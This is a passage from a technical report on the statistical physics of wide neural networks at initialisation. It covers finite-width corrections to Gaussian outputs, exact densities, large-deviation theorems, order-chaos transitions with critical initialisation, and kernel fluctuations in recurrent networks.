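Integrating over the response fields leaves an action for the outputs alone. For one input and k outputs, with r² = Σ_i y_i², it is to order 1/n

S(y) = −(r²/2C̄) [1 + (k + 2) Var C/(2C̄²)] + (Var C/8C̄⁴) r⁴.

The quartic coefficient is again Var C/8, now divided by C̄⁴ because each ỹ_i becomes −y_i/C̄. Banta and colleagues find the same coefficient by matching the fourth cumulant of the outputs.

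If the formula is applied to a hidden layer, k is the width n, and the correction k Var C/(2C̄²) in the bracket no longer shrinks as the network widens. This correction comes from the factor C^{−k/2}, which normalises the Gaussian density and fluctuates with the kernel. Banta and colleagues represent this factor by extra anticommuting variables, which physicists call ghosts, and the ghosts' contributions cancel the terms proportional to the number of neurons. Keeping the response fields also avoids the problem, because ⟨ỹ_i ỹ_i⟩ = 0.

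The quartic term is positive, so it makes large outputs more probable. For one output, let u = y/√C̄ be the output in standard deviations and v = Var C/C̄² the relative variance of the kernel. To leading order the action is −½u² + (v/8)u⁴. It falls until u reaches √(2/v) and then rises without limit. As with the negative g in the first section, exp(S) is therefore not a probability density. This happens for every activation function whose kernel fluctuates. (With the sign function, φ² is always 1, so for a single input the kernel doesn't fluctuate and the output is exactly Gaussian.)

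The remedy is to expand the exponential as well:

p(y) ≈ N(y; 0, C̄) [1 + (v/8)(u⁴ − 6u² + 3)].

This is the start of an Edgeworth series, the standard expansion of a nearly Gaussian density in its higher cumulants. It integrates to one, and its variance and fourth cumulant are exactly C̄ and 3 Var C. But its tails are those of a Gaussian multiplied by a polynomial, and higher orders only raise the polynomial's degree.

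### One linear hidden layer, solved exactly

The toy network of the earlier sections, whose kernel has a rescaled chi-squared distribution, shows how much this matters. Here the integral over C has a closed form:

p(y) = [√(n/π)/Γ(n/2)] (√n|y|/2)^{(n−1)/2} K_{(n−1)/2}(√n|y|).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, and K is the modified Bessel function of the second kind. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, in *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks* (2021), give the formula for any number of outputs. They also noticed that at any even width n, the output has the distribution of a sum of n/2 independent Laplace variables. At width 2 the output is a single Laplace variable with density exp(−√2|y|)/√2, which has a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails.

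The excess kurtosis is 6/n, which matches 3 Var C. For large |y|, the Bessel function decays as exp(−√n|y|), so the tails are exponential at every finite width.

The table compares the exact density at width 100 with the two approximations. Each entry is a density divided by the standard Gaussian density at the same point.

| Output, in standard deviations | Exact | Expansion to first order | Quartic term kept in the exponent |
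|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.008 | 1.008 | 1.008 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 15 |
| 8 | 247 | 10 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 111,000 | 25 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |

The expansion is very accurate up to four standard deviations. At ten, its prediction is too small by a factor of about 4,500, while the quartic action's is too large by a factor of more than 100,000. These errors matter only for questions about extreme outputs, because outputs beyond six standard deviations are so rare that they hardly affect the variance or the fourth moment.

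One can also find where the expansion breaks down. Write y = s√n, so that s measures the output in units of √n standard deviations. At large n the integral over C has a saddle point of its own, and

−ln p(y) ≈ n × the minimum over C of [ s²/(2C) + ½(C − 1 − ln C) ].

The first term is the cost of a large output given the kernel, and the second is the rate function γ(C) of this network. The minimum lies at C* = ½(1 + √(1 + 4s²)), and its value is

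½(√(1 + 4s²) − 1) − ½ ln C*.

For small s this is s²/2 − s⁴/4 + …, and multiplying by n gives y²/2 − y⁴/(4n) + …, which are the Gaussian and quartic terms of the action. For large s it approaches s, which gives the exponential tail. The square root makes the power series converge only for s below ½. At width 100, adding terms therefore improves the approximation to the logarithm of the density out to five standard deviations, but beyond that the series diverges. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan call the heavy tails "an essentially non-perturbative effect".

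C* is the most likely kernel given an output of that size. At s = 1 it is 1.62. An output of ten standard deviations from a network of width 100 therefore typically comes from a kernel 62% above its mean and a draw of the output weights that is a 7.9-standard-deviation event given that kernel.

### Deep networks

In a deep linear network without biases, each hidden layer multiplies the kernel by an independent factor χ²_n/n, and the squared output y² is the last kernel times an independent χ²_1 factor. The average of any power of y² is therefore a product of averages, one per layer, each a ratio of gamma functions. Meijer G-functions are the general class of functions with moments of this form, and they include the exponential and the Bessel function above. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan used them to write the exact output density of a deep linear network, and Noci and colleagues did so independently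 a few weeks later.

For ReLU networks the density is a sum of such functions, because a layer with k active neurons acts on a given input like a linear layer of width k. The output density is therefore a mixture of the densities of narrower linear networks, with a binomial weight for the number of active neurons in each layer. The output is exactly zero if any layer has no active neurons, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 2^{−n})^L. This is 0.3% for three layers of width 10 but 58% for three layers of width 2. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan drew 100 million samples from networks with one to three hidden layers and widths between 1 and 100, and the histograms match the exact densities. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) rewrites the density of a deep ReLU network, apart from the spike at zero, as a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which is the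 form given at the start of this section.

The kurtosis ⟨y⁴⟩/⟨y²⟩² has a simple formula. Without biases it is

3(1 + 2/n)^L for a linear network and 3(1 + 5/n)^L for a ReLU network,

whatever the value of σ_w. (Noci and colleagues, who derive the ReLU formula, count layers of weights, so their exponent is L − 1.) A Gaussian has kurtosis 3. A ReLU network of width 100 has 3.15 with one hidden layer, 4.9 with ten and 34 with fifty. If the layers have different widths, each contributes its own factor, so one bottleneck is enough to spoil the Gaussian. A linear network with hidden widths 100, 2 and 100 has kurtosis 6.2, compared with 3.2 when all three layers have width 100. Biases can stop the growth. In the ReLU network with σ_w² = 1.2, disturbances of the kernel die out after a few layers, and the excess kurtosis levels off at the 8.4/n quoted above.

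We can also check the first-order expansion against the exact moments. For a linear network, v/8 equals L/(4n), as Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan find. For a ReLU network, they print a coefficient of 5/4 in place of 1/4, but their own moment formula gives 5/8, which also follows from the kurtosis.

When depth grows in proportion to width, L = γn, the outputs don't become Gaussian. Noci and colleagues show that for σ_w² = 2 the moments of a ReLU network's output approach those of a Gaussian variable multiplied by an independent log-normal variable (one whose logarithm is Gaussian). In simulations at width 100, with depths up to 50 and 10,000 draws, this mixture fits the distribution closely. They could not conclude that the distribution converges, because other distributions have the same moments as a log-normal one.

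In the chain of kernels, C_{L+1} is C_1 times a product of L independent factors with the same distribution, so its logarithm is a sum to which the central limit theorem applies. The probability of a silent layer is at most L/2ⁿ, which vanishes in the limit. With C_1 = 1, ln C tends to a Gaussian with mean −5γ/2 and variance 5γ. For fifty layers of width 100, the median kernel is 29% of the mean, because most draws produce a network with small outputs and a few draws with very large outputs raise the mean.

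Depth also changes the shape of the far tail. For any fixed width, the output density of a linear or ReLU network with L hidden layers decays roughly as exp(−c|y|^{2/(L+1)}), where c is a positive constant. The power of |y| is 2 for a Gaussian, 1 for one hidden layer and ½ for three. These tails are heavier than a Gaussian's, but even at large depth they fall faster than any inverse power of |y|, so every moment is finite. Vladimirova and colleagues had earlier proved a tail bound with this power, and Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan recover it from the exact moments. *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (2021) extends this description of the tails to other weight distributions.

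All these exact densities are for networks with one input and no biases. The method relies on rotational symmetry, and Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan saw no clear way to extend it to several inputs. For linear networks, *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) has since given exact formulas that cover all inputs jointly, after conditioning on training data. For other networks with several inputs, one has to use the action.

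### Kernels far from typical

The action S(C, C̃) contains more than its expansion around the saddle point. Fix a kernel C_ℓ that need not be typical, and extremise the layer's term in the action over the conjugate kernel. Up to a factor of −n, the result is

I(C_ℓ | C_{ℓ−1}) = max over C̃ of { Σ_{α,β} C̃(α,β) [C_ℓ(α,β) − σ_b²] − ln ⟨exp( σ_w² Σ_{α,β} C̃(α,β) φ(h(α)) φ(h(β)) )⟩ },

where C̃ is now real and the average is over a Gaussian h with covariance C_{ℓ−1}. This is the rate function for one step of the chain. The probability of an entire sequence of kernels is roughly exp(−n Σ_ℓ I(C_ℓ | C_{ℓ−1})). To get the probability of an unusual final kernel, one minimises the sum over all the kernels in between, because the least improbable route dominates.

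In a single ReLU layer without biases, the maximisation gives I = 0.065 for a kernel twice its typical value. It also gives the most likely way to reach this value, in which 57% of the neurons are active instead of 50% and the pre-activations of the active ones have 1.75 times their usual variance. At width 100, the probability that the kernel at least doubles is roughly 10⁻⁴. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would put it at 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the quadratic expansion of the action badly underestimates the probability of such events. For a kernel of zero, the formula gives I = ln 2, which corresponds to the probability 2^{−n} that no neuron is active.

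In a deep network the layers share the work. For a linear network the cheapest way to double the final kernel is for every layer to contribute the same factor, 2^{1/L}. With one hidden layer the exponent is 0.153n. With four, each layer only has to exceed its typical value by 19%, and the exponent drops to 0.032n. This explains why the tails grow heavier with depth. Minimising over the kernel and the output together gives, for very large outputs of a linear network with σ_w = 1 and C_1 = 1,

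−ln p(y) ≈ ½(L + 1) n (y²/n)^{1/(L+1)}.

With L = 0 this is the Gaussian y²/2, and with L = 1 it is the √n|y| of the Bessel function.

The sharing is among neurons as well as layers, and the sharing among neurons depends on the activation function. Vogel describes linear growth of φ as the critical case. If φ grows faster, one neuron can produce a large kernel alone. For example, if φ(h) = h² and the pre-activations have variance 1, a single pre-activation of size (nδ)^{1/4} raises the layer average of φ² by δ. This has probability about exp(−½√(nδ)), which for a wide layer is much larger than exp(−cn) for any fixed positive c, so the formula for I no longer describes large kernels.

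### The theorems

Probability theory has a precise version of these estimates. A large-deviation principle with speed n and rate function I is a pair of bounds on the probability of any set of outcomes. Together, the bounds imply that this probability is exp(−n × the smallest value of I in the set), up to factors that grow or shrink more slowly than exponentially. Cramér's theorem gives such a principle for an average of n independent, identically distributed terms. Each step of the kernel chain is an average of this kind once the previous kernel is known, but the previous kernel is itself random. A 1997 theorem of Chaganty makes it possible to combine the large-deviation principles for the individual steps.

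Macci, Pacchiarotti and Torrisi carried this out for bounded activation functions, which excludes the ReLU. Vogel extended the result to functions that grow at most linearly, for any finite set of inputs, and reduced the minimisation in the rate function for the outputs from two families of matrices to one. Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization*, found that one implication in Vogel's proof does not hold in general and replaced the argument. They also extended the result from outputs at finitely many inputs to the output as a whole function. For any given function on a bounded, closed region of input space, their theorem gives the exponential rate at which the probability of the network's output, divided by √n, being close to that function decays as the network widens. The theorem covers every activation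 function of bounded slope, including the ReLU, and they state it for networks without biases.

The output must be divided by √n because an output of fixed size doesn't become exponentially rare as the network widens. The rate function for the rescaled output is the one already used for the toy network, which is the minimum over the last kernel of a Gaussian term plus the kernel's own rate function. It gives the exponent but not the prefactor. For an output of ten standard deviations at width 100, the rate function gives exp(−37.7), while the exact density is exp(−39.3), about a fifth as large.

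Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli (2026), in *Large Deviation Principles for Convolutional Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved the first theorem of this kind for convolutional networks, the standard architecture for images before transformers. A convolutional layer applies many small arrays of weights to every patch of an image, and each array produces one channel. The channels replace the neurons, and n is now proportional to their number. Since all positions in an image share the same weights, they become correlated for the same reason that replicas do, and the kernel has one row for each pair of input and position. Ten images with 784 positions each give a matrix with 7,840 rows. The rate function is otherwise the one above, with the product φφ replaced by an average over the patch. The theorem allows the usual variants, such as pooling (merging neighbouring positions), and includes the fully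 connected network as the case of a single position.

Bassetti and colleagues also show that conditioning on a finite set of noisy training examples does not change the rate function. As in the saddle-point calculation, a fixed amount of data contributes too little to the exponent to change the kernel of a sufficiently wide network.

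## How signals travel through depth: order, chaos and critical initialisation

At infinite width, every layer applies the same map to the kernel, so a deep network iterates that map many times, and its output depends only on the information that survives. For one input, this is the signal strength, C_ℓ(α,α). For two inputs, it also includes their correlation, which usually matters more in practice because a network can't distinguish two photographs if its deep layers respond to both in the same way.

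### Two rates

Let C* be the fixed point of the recursion for one input, so that C* = σ_b² + σ_w²⟨φ²⟩. Each layer multiplies a small deviation from C* by F, the slope that appeared in the variance formula. In terms of the activation function,

F = σ_w²⟨φ′²⟩ + σ_w²⟨φφ″⟩.

Now take two similar inputs whose kernels have both settled at C*. At any one neuron their pre-activations differ by a small amount d = h(α) − h(β). This difference is independent of the sum h(α) + h(β), since the two variances are equal and the covariance of the sum and the difference is therefore zero. The activation function turns d into roughly φ′(h)d. In the next layer the biases cancel, because both inputs receive the same ones, and the mean squared distance D = ⟨d²⟩ becomes

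D_{ℓ+1} = σ_w²⟨φ′(h)² d²⟩ = χ D_ℓ, with χ = σ_w²⟨φ′²⟩.

Nearby inputs draw together when χ is below 1, the ordered phase, and move apart when χ is above 1, the chaotic phase. The boundary at χ = 1 is often called the edge of chaos.

In the ordered phase, D falls by a factor of e every −1/ln χ layers, a number called the correlation depth. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) derived both this depth and the shorter depth −1/ln F for a single input, building on work by Poole and colleagues that had identified the two phases. For the hyperbolic tangent, φφ″ is never positive, so F is smaller than χ, and information about a signal's strength is lost in fewer layers than information about how two signals differ.

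*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explains the phases intuitively. When σ_b is much larger than σ_w, the shared bias dominates every pre-activation, and the inputs become indistinguishable. When σ_w is much larger, the random weights dominate, and the responses to different inputs diverge from one another.

In the chaotic phase, the correlation ρ of the two inputs settles at a value ρ* below 1. Near this value, each layer multiplies the remaining deviation from ρ* by σ_w²⟨φ′(h(α))φ′(h(β))⟩, evaluated at ρ*. This multiplier is less than 1 and defines the correlation depth on the chaotic side. A chaotic network therefore also loses information about its inputs, by making all pairs equally dissimilar.

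### Three tanh networks

The easiest way to find critical values for the hyperbolic tangent is to choose C* first. The condition χ = 1 then gives σ_w² = 1/⟨φ′²⟩, and the fixed-point equation gives σ_b² = C* − σ_w²⟨φ²⟩. Numerical integration gives critical pairs (σ_w², σ_b²) of (2.15, 0.15) for C* = 1 and (1.69, 0.04) for C* = 0.5. As C* goes to zero, the pair approaches (1, 0), where the critical line ends.

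The table compares three networks that all have C* = 1. The ordered one is the tanh network from the calculation of the mean kernel's shift.

| | Ordered | Critical | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ_w² | 2.00 | 2.15 | 2.54 |
| σ_b² | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0 |
| F | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| χ | 0.93 | 1 | 1.18 |
| Depth scale for one signal's strength (layers) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Correlation depth (layers) | 13.5 | infinite | 13.9 |
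| Limiting correlation of two inputs | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The strength of a signal fades within about a layer in all three networks and shows no special behaviour at the boundary, but the correlation depth diverges there. In the chaotic network, two inputs with correlation 0.9999 have a correlation of about 0.987 thirty layers later, and eventually become uncorrelated.

At χ = 1 the linear approximation predicts no change, so the next term decides what happens. Expanding the recursion to second order in ε = 1 − ρ gives

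ε_{ℓ+1} = ε_ℓ − ½σ_w² C*⟨φ″²⟩ ε_ℓ².

The solution decays as 1/ℓ instead of exponentially. For the critical network in the table it is about 3.1/ℓ, so after 100 layers two initially unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.97. Networks on most of the critical line therefore still lose information, but more slowly.

### The ReLU

The slope of a ReLU is 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, so χ = ½σ_w², which equals F. Setting χ = 1 gives σ_w² = 2. At that value, any bias variance would make the kernel grow by σ_b² per layer, so the critical initialisation is σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0, which engineers call Kaiming initialisation.

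The ReLU is a slightly unusual case because multiplying its input by any positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. In a network without biases, σ_w therefore scales every entry of the kernel by a common factor and has no effect on angles. With σ_w² = 2.5, the mean squared distance between two inputs grows by 25% per layer, but so do their squared lengths. Above σ_w² = 2, signals in a ReLU network grow, but there is no chaotic phase in which similar inputs become dissimilar.

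For ReLU, the angle θ between two inputs shrinks slowly with depth at any σ_w. Expanding the arc-cosine formula for small angles gives θ_{ℓ+1} ≈ θ_ℓ − θ_ℓ²/(3π), so θ_ℓ ≈ 3π/ℓ at large depth. Two images that start perpendicular are 31° apart in layer 10 and about 5° apart in layer 100. As a result, 1 − ρ falls as 1/ℓ², which is faster than for the hyperbolic tangent because the kink in the ReLU makes ⟨φ″²⟩ infinite.

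### A point where angles survive

*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) studies the end of the critical line, at σ_w = 1/φ′(0) and σ_b = 0, for smooth, bounded activation functions with φ(0) = 0. There the fixed point is C* = 0 and both F and χ equal 1, so the kernel also decays slowly. At depth ℓ, it is about 1/(2ℓ) for the hyperbolic tangent and about 1/ℓ for a sine activation.

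Letting the signal shrink towards zero helps preserve angles, because φ becomes closer to linear as the pre-activations shrink, and a linear layer of infinite width leaves angles unchanged. In layer ℓ the correlation changes by an amount proportional to C_ℓ², or about 1/ℓ², so the total change over infinitely many layers is finite.

The sine makes this easy to check, because its kernel recursion has a closed form. For two inputs with the same kernel C_ℓ it reduces to

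ρ_{ℓ+1} = sinh(ρ_ℓ C_ℓ)/sinh C_ℓ.

Starting from C_1 = 1, an initial correlation of 0.5 settles at about 0.41 and one of 0.9 at about 0.86. Because these limits differ, even an infinitely deep network of this kind retains information about how similar its inputs were. The result requires φ″(0) = 0. When Combette and colleagues added ½sin² to the sine, simulated correlations collapsed layer after layer whatever their initial value.

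With no biases and a smaller σ_w, the signal also shrinks to zero, but exponentially, and angles may again be preserved. In the simulations, the correlations followed the critical behaviour for a few dozen layers and then fell to zero because the numbers became too small for the computer to represent.

Combette and colleagues also place two common initialisations for sine networks on this map. PyTorch's default corresponds to σ_w² = 1/3 and σ_b² = 1/n, which is deep in the ordered phase. Because the bias variance is so small, χ is close to 1/3 and the correlation depth is less than one layer. The original initialisation of SIREN, a well-known sine network, is close to σ_w² = 2 without biases. The closed-form recursion then gives C* = 0.80 and χ = 1.20, so the network is chaotic.

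### Two copies and a Lyapunov exponent

In a chaotic dynamical system, two almost identical starting points separate exponentially, at a rate given by the largest Lyapunov exponent λ. In a layered network, the squared distance scales as χ^ℓ, so the distance scales as exp(λℓ) with λ = ½ ln χ, which changes sign at χ = 1.

Grosvenor and Jefferson obtain the same threshold from the saddle point of their action, using a method that Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers introduced for neural networks. Their network evolves in continuous time:

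dh/dt = −γh + Wφ(h) + b + noise,

where γ is a positive constant. They take two copies of it with the same weights, the same biases and the same noise, and start them in slightly different states. Averaging over the shared weights couples the copies, as it couples replicas in the derivation of the action. The saddle point then gives an equation for the correlation between the state of one copy at time t and the state of the other at time s.

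If the copies coincide, this correlation equals the autocorrelation c(t − s) of a single copy. The calculation asks whether that solution is stable. Add a small perturbation k(t, s) to it and keep only first-order terms:

(∂_t + γ)(∂_s + γ) k = σ_w²⟨φ′(h(t)) φ′(h(s))⟩ k.

Now try k = exp(λ(t + s)) ψ(τ) with τ = t − s. The result is

−ψ″ + [γ² − σ_w²⟨φ′(h(t)) φ′(h(s))⟩] ψ = Eψ, with E = γ² − (λ + γ)².

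This has the form of the one-dimensional Schrödinger equation, with the square bracket as the potential and E as the energy. A perturbation grows if λ is positive, which requires a solution with negative energy. The potential is lowest at τ = 0, where the two times coincide and the average becomes ⟨φ′²⟩. If σ_w²⟨φ′²⟩ is smaller than γ², the potential is positive everywhere, so no solution has negative energy and the copies converge. Chaos therefore requires χ ≥ 1 when γ = 1.

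Grosvenor and Jefferson point out that their argument gives a necessary condition and doesn't prove that a state of negative energy exists above the threshold. This gap doesn't arise for a layered network, because D_{ℓ+1} = χD_ℓ holds on both sides of χ = 1.

### Gradients and the early training experiments

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, the derivative of the error with respect to that weight. The derivatives pass backwards through the network, and each layer multiplies their mean square by χ if all layers have the same width. Over 100 layers, the gradient's mean square shrinks by a factor of about 1,600 in the table's ordered network and grows by a factor of 13 million in the chaotic one. Schoenholz and colleagues derived the multiplication by χ by treating the weights on the backward pass as independent of those on the forward pass, and used it to explain vanishing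 and exploding gradients, two failures that practitioners already knew.

They then proposed that a network can be trained only if information can pass through it. To test this, they trained fully connected networks of many depths on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). On both data sets, training succeeded when the depth was not much larger than the correlation depth. By this rule, the ordered network in the table, with a correlation depth of 13.5 layers, could be trained at a depth of a few dozen layers but not at several hundred.

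The same paper shows that dropout removes the critical point. Dropout is a training technique that sets activations to zero at random, keeping each with probability p. Two copies of the same image then lose different activations and no longer produce identical responses. Without biases, once the kernel has settled, a correlation of 1 in one layer becomes p in the next. A correlation of 1 is therefore not a fixed point for any p below 1, and the correlation depth stays finite for all weight variances.

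*Opening the Black Box* (2024) still requires that the depth not exceed the correlation length, so deeper networks must start closer to the edge of chaos. But χ = 1 controls gradients only on average over directions, so a network that satisfies it may still stretch some directions enormously and flatten others. Dynamical isometry is the stronger property that the whole network preserves lengths in every direction. Combette and colleagues show that it fails at their critical point, because the overall gradient decays as a power of the depth. Orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths exactly, reduce the spread between directions but don't stop this decay.

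### Depth over width

The results so far hold at infinite width. At finite width every layer adds a sampling error to the kernel, and at criticality later layers do not damp it. For a ReLU network with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, F = 1 and each layer adds a relative variance of 5/n, so the variance formula gives a total of 5L/n. The exact value, already implicit in the kurtosis formula for the outputs, is

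(1 + 5/n)^L − 1.

At width 1,000 with 20 layers, the first-order value is 0.100 and the exact value is 0.105. At width 100 and the same depth, they are 1.0 and 1.65, so the expansion is no longer useful. Its accuracy depends on the ratio of depth to width, L/n, so a critical network with twice the depth needs twice the width to be equally close to the Gaussian limit.

Away from criticality, the variance levels off and the depth scale −1/ln F replaces L. The plateau value contains the factor 1/(1 − F²), which is about half this depth scale when F is close to 1.

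The tanh network in the critical column of the table has χ = 1 but F = 0.39, so its kernel variance for a single input levels off after a few layers. The depth-to-width ratio matters again when there are two inputs. If the inputs are close together, each layer multiplies their squared distance D by a random factor, and the variance of ln D grows by about 4.6/n per layer. Most of this growth (3.8/n) is sampling error in the average of φ′²d², and the rest comes from fluctuations of the kernel C.

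At the end of the critical line, where C* = 0, F_ℓ is about 1 − 2/ℓ. The variance formula then gives a relative kernel variance of about 2ℓ/(3n) for the hyperbolic tangent and the sine, a third of the value for a linear network. Combette and colleagues find the same growth in proportion to ℓ/n. They also find that it disappears with orthogonal weights, for which the relative variance stays of order 1/n at any depth. The reason is that a Gaussian matrix changes the length of the vector it acts on by a random amount, and an orthogonal matrix scaled by σ_w changes it by a fixed factor. What remains comes from the activation function, which is nearly linear there. (The action derived earlier does not cover this case, because the entries of an orthogonal matrix are not independent.)

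In simulations of sine networks of width 512 with Gaussian weights, the correlations behaved like a random walk, although their averages followed the infinite-width prediction. With orthogonal weights, the correlations in each network stayed close to that prediction.

Grosvenor and Jefferson expand in the same ratio, with their total time T in place of L. They note that terms with fewer powers of depth than of 1/n also exist and can matter in practice. For 10 layers of width 100, (L/n)³ and L/n² are both 0.001, so a third-order calculation in L/n should also include the L/n² term.

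### Does finite width move the critical point?

There is some evidence that finite width shifts the critical point. For a bias variance of 0.05, the infinite-width theory puts the critical σ_w² of a tanh network at 1.76. Grosvenor and Jefferson quote an earlier experiment at width 784 in which the transition appeared to lie at about 1.55. However, *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the infinitely wide network as a good starting point for studying networks of practical width.

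Explaining such a shift was one of Grosvenor and Jefferson's original aims. They compute corrections to the correlation length with Feynman diagrams, first for a linear network and then for a hyperbolic tangent cut off after its cubic term. In the linear case the lowest-order correlation length is

ξ_0 = 1/√(γ² − σ_w²).

The calculation gives two corrections to the correlation length, one proportional to T/n and another that persists at infinite width. With γ = 1 and σ_w² = 0.5, the infinite-width correction raises the correlation length from 1.41 to 2.12, and the T/n correction adds another 0.06 at T/n = 0.1. Neither correction changes where the correlation length diverges, which is at σ_w² = γ². Including the cubic term produces a new divergence, but it lies beyond the original one, where the expansion no longer applies.

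They advise scepticism about this lack of a shift because their series converges only for small enough σ_w² and breaks down at the critical point.

The correction at infinite width has a separate problem, which the linear network exposes. At infinite width the input that a neuron receives through the weights, Wh, is Gaussian with autocorrelation σ_w²c(τ). Without biases, and with κ for the strength of the noise, the Fourier transform of the equation of motion gives

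(ω² + γ²) c(ω) = κ + σ_w² c(ω).

Its solution decays over exactly ξ_0, so the lowest-order answer is already complete. The further correction counts the feedback through the weights a second time. The T/n correction builds on that result, so it contains the same error.

A second difficulty is that the 2021 theory used the same weights at every layer, which is right for a recurrent network but not for a feedforward one. Jefferson and Ramakrishnan (2026) point this out in *Deep neural networks as lattice gauge theories* and rebuild the theory with independent weights and discrete layers. The name "lattice gauge theory" comes from a symmetry in which renumbering the neurons of a layer changes nothing if the adjacent weight matrices change to match. The layers thus resemble the sites of a lattice, and the weights resemble the gauge fields that connect neighbouring sites in particle physics.

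To respect this symmetry they write the update as

h_ℓ = W_ℓ [h_{ℓ−1} + aφ(h_{ℓ−1})] + a b_ℓ,

where a is the spacing between layers. This isn't the ordinary network of this report, even at a = 1, because h + φ(h) has taken the place of φ(h). With a hyperbolic tangent and no biases the slope at zero doubles, and the critical σ_w² drops from 1 to ¼. Jefferson and Ramakrishnan themselves ask whether their equation describes a modified network with something like a residual connection, which carries a layer's input past its activation function.

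They sum the corrections that persist at infinite width, sketch the diagrams of order 1/n, and leave experiments to a companion paper. They do not calculate any shift in the critical point. The kernels form a Markov chain in their model too, which makes the lowest-order recursion exact as n grows. This is hard to reconcile with their infinite-width corrections.

For a ReLU network without biases, the critical value of σ_w² can be found without diagrams, and it depends on the definition of critical. The mean kernel changes by a factor of exactly ½σ_w² per layer at every width n, so it is preserved when σ_w² = 2. In a typical draw, however, the logarithm of the kernel changes by about ln(½σ_w²) − 5/(2n) per layer, so the typical kernel neither grows nor shrinks when σ_w² is about 2 + 5/n.

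At width 784 this is an increase of 0.3%. The reported shift for the tanh network is a decrease of 12%, and a correction of order 1/n would need a coefficient of about 90 to produce it.

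## Recurrent, residual and attention networks

In a fully connected feedforward network, the kernels form a Markov chain because the distribution of later kernels depends on those before layer ℓ only through C_ℓ. Other architectures lose this property because a recurrent network reuses its weights, a residual network carries each neuron's state forward, and an attention layer multiplies activations by one another. In each case the average over the weights can still be computed, but the resulting theory has different collective variables.

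### Recurrent networks: a kernel with two time indices

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step:

h(t) = W φ(h(t−1)) + b.

The input enters at the first step through weights of its own, and separate output weights read the state at the last step. The biases may be static, meaning the same at every step, or fresh, meaning redrawn at every step. As mentioned earlier, the average over shared weights gives a kernel for each pair of times. For one input it is

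C(t,s) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/n) Σ_i φ(h_i(t−1)) φ(h_i(s−1)).

(With fresh biases, σ_b² appears only for t = s.) The derivation of the action otherwise goes through as before and gives

S = n { −Σ_{t,s} C̃(t,s) [C(t,s) − σ_b²] + ln ⟨exp( σ_w² Σ_{t,s} C̃(t,s) φ(h(t−1)) φ(h(s−1)) )⟩ }.

The average is over the whole history of a single neuron, and this history is Gaussian with covariance C. Segadlo and colleagues cover both architectures with one formula, in which a factor M_{ts} is 1 for every pair of times in a recurrent network and 0 for t ≠ s in a feedforward one. In the feedforward case, the neuron's values in different layers are independent, so the logarithm splits into one term per layer.

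At the saddle point C̃ is again zero, and

C(t,s) = σ_b² + σ_w² ⟨φ(h(t−1)) φ(h(s−1))⟩.

For t = s, the average involves only h(t−1), whose variance is C(t−1,t−1). The equal-time entries therefore obey exactly the feedforward recursion, which does not involve the entries for different times. A readout at one time step thus has the same infinite-width kernel as a feedforward network of the corresponding depth. The same holds for several inputs, because the recursion closes for each pair of inputs at equal times. This argument also justifies the annealed approximation, an old shortcut that turns a recurrent network into a feedforward one by redrawing its weights at every step.

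The entries for different times matter when a task requires reading the network at several steps, as in processing a sequence. They vanish if the activation function is odd, the biases are drawn independently at each step and the input arrives only at the first step. They do not vanish for a ReLU, because its activations have a positive mean.

### Why recurrent kernels fluctuate more

A disturbance of the equal-time kernel travels forward in the same way in both architectures, multiplied at each step by the slope F. The sampling errors behave differently. In a recurrent network, the errors of different steps are correlated, and Segadlo and colleagues find for the last step T

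Var C(T,T) = (1/n) Σ_{t,s} F^{T−t} F^{T−s} G(t,s), with G(t,s) = σ_w⁴ Cov(φ(h(t−1))², φ(h(s−1))²),

written here for a constant F. A feedforward network has only the terms with t = s. For a ReLU all the additional terms are positive.

The ReLU example with σ_w² = 1.2 and σ_b² = 0.2 illustrates the size of the effect. In this case F = 0.6 and the kernel settles at 0.5. The table lists the leading-order values at late times.

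| Network | Correlation of a neuron's pre-activations at two late steps or layers | n × variance of the kernel | Standard deviation at width 100, relative to the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0 | 0.70 | 17% |
| Recurrent, fresh biases | 0.28 | 1.08 | 21% |
| Recurrent, static biases | 1 | 2.81 | 34% |

With static biases, the recurrent network settles into a fixed point, so it repeats the same sampling error at every step. Its variance is (1 + F)/(1 − F) times that of the feedforward network, a factor that equals 4 here and diverges as F approaches 1. If the activation function is odd and the biases are redrawn at every step, states at different times are uncorrelated (G(t,s) = 0 for t ≠ s), and the recurrent and feedforward networks have the same variance to order 1/n.

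Segadlo and colleagues also tested recurrent ReLU networks for Gaussian outputs, using 2,000 draws of the weights. They measured distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of samples within each distribution with the similarity of samples between the two. With 15 time steps, the discrepancy fell quickly with width, as it did for feedforward networks. At width 500 and σ_w² = 1.6, recurrent networks were farther from the limit than feedforward ones once the depth or duration reached about 15. One explanation they offer is that the recurrent part has n² independent weights however long it runs, while the number in a feedforward network grows with depth. Convergence was also slower with static biases than with fresh ones, in line with the variances in the table.

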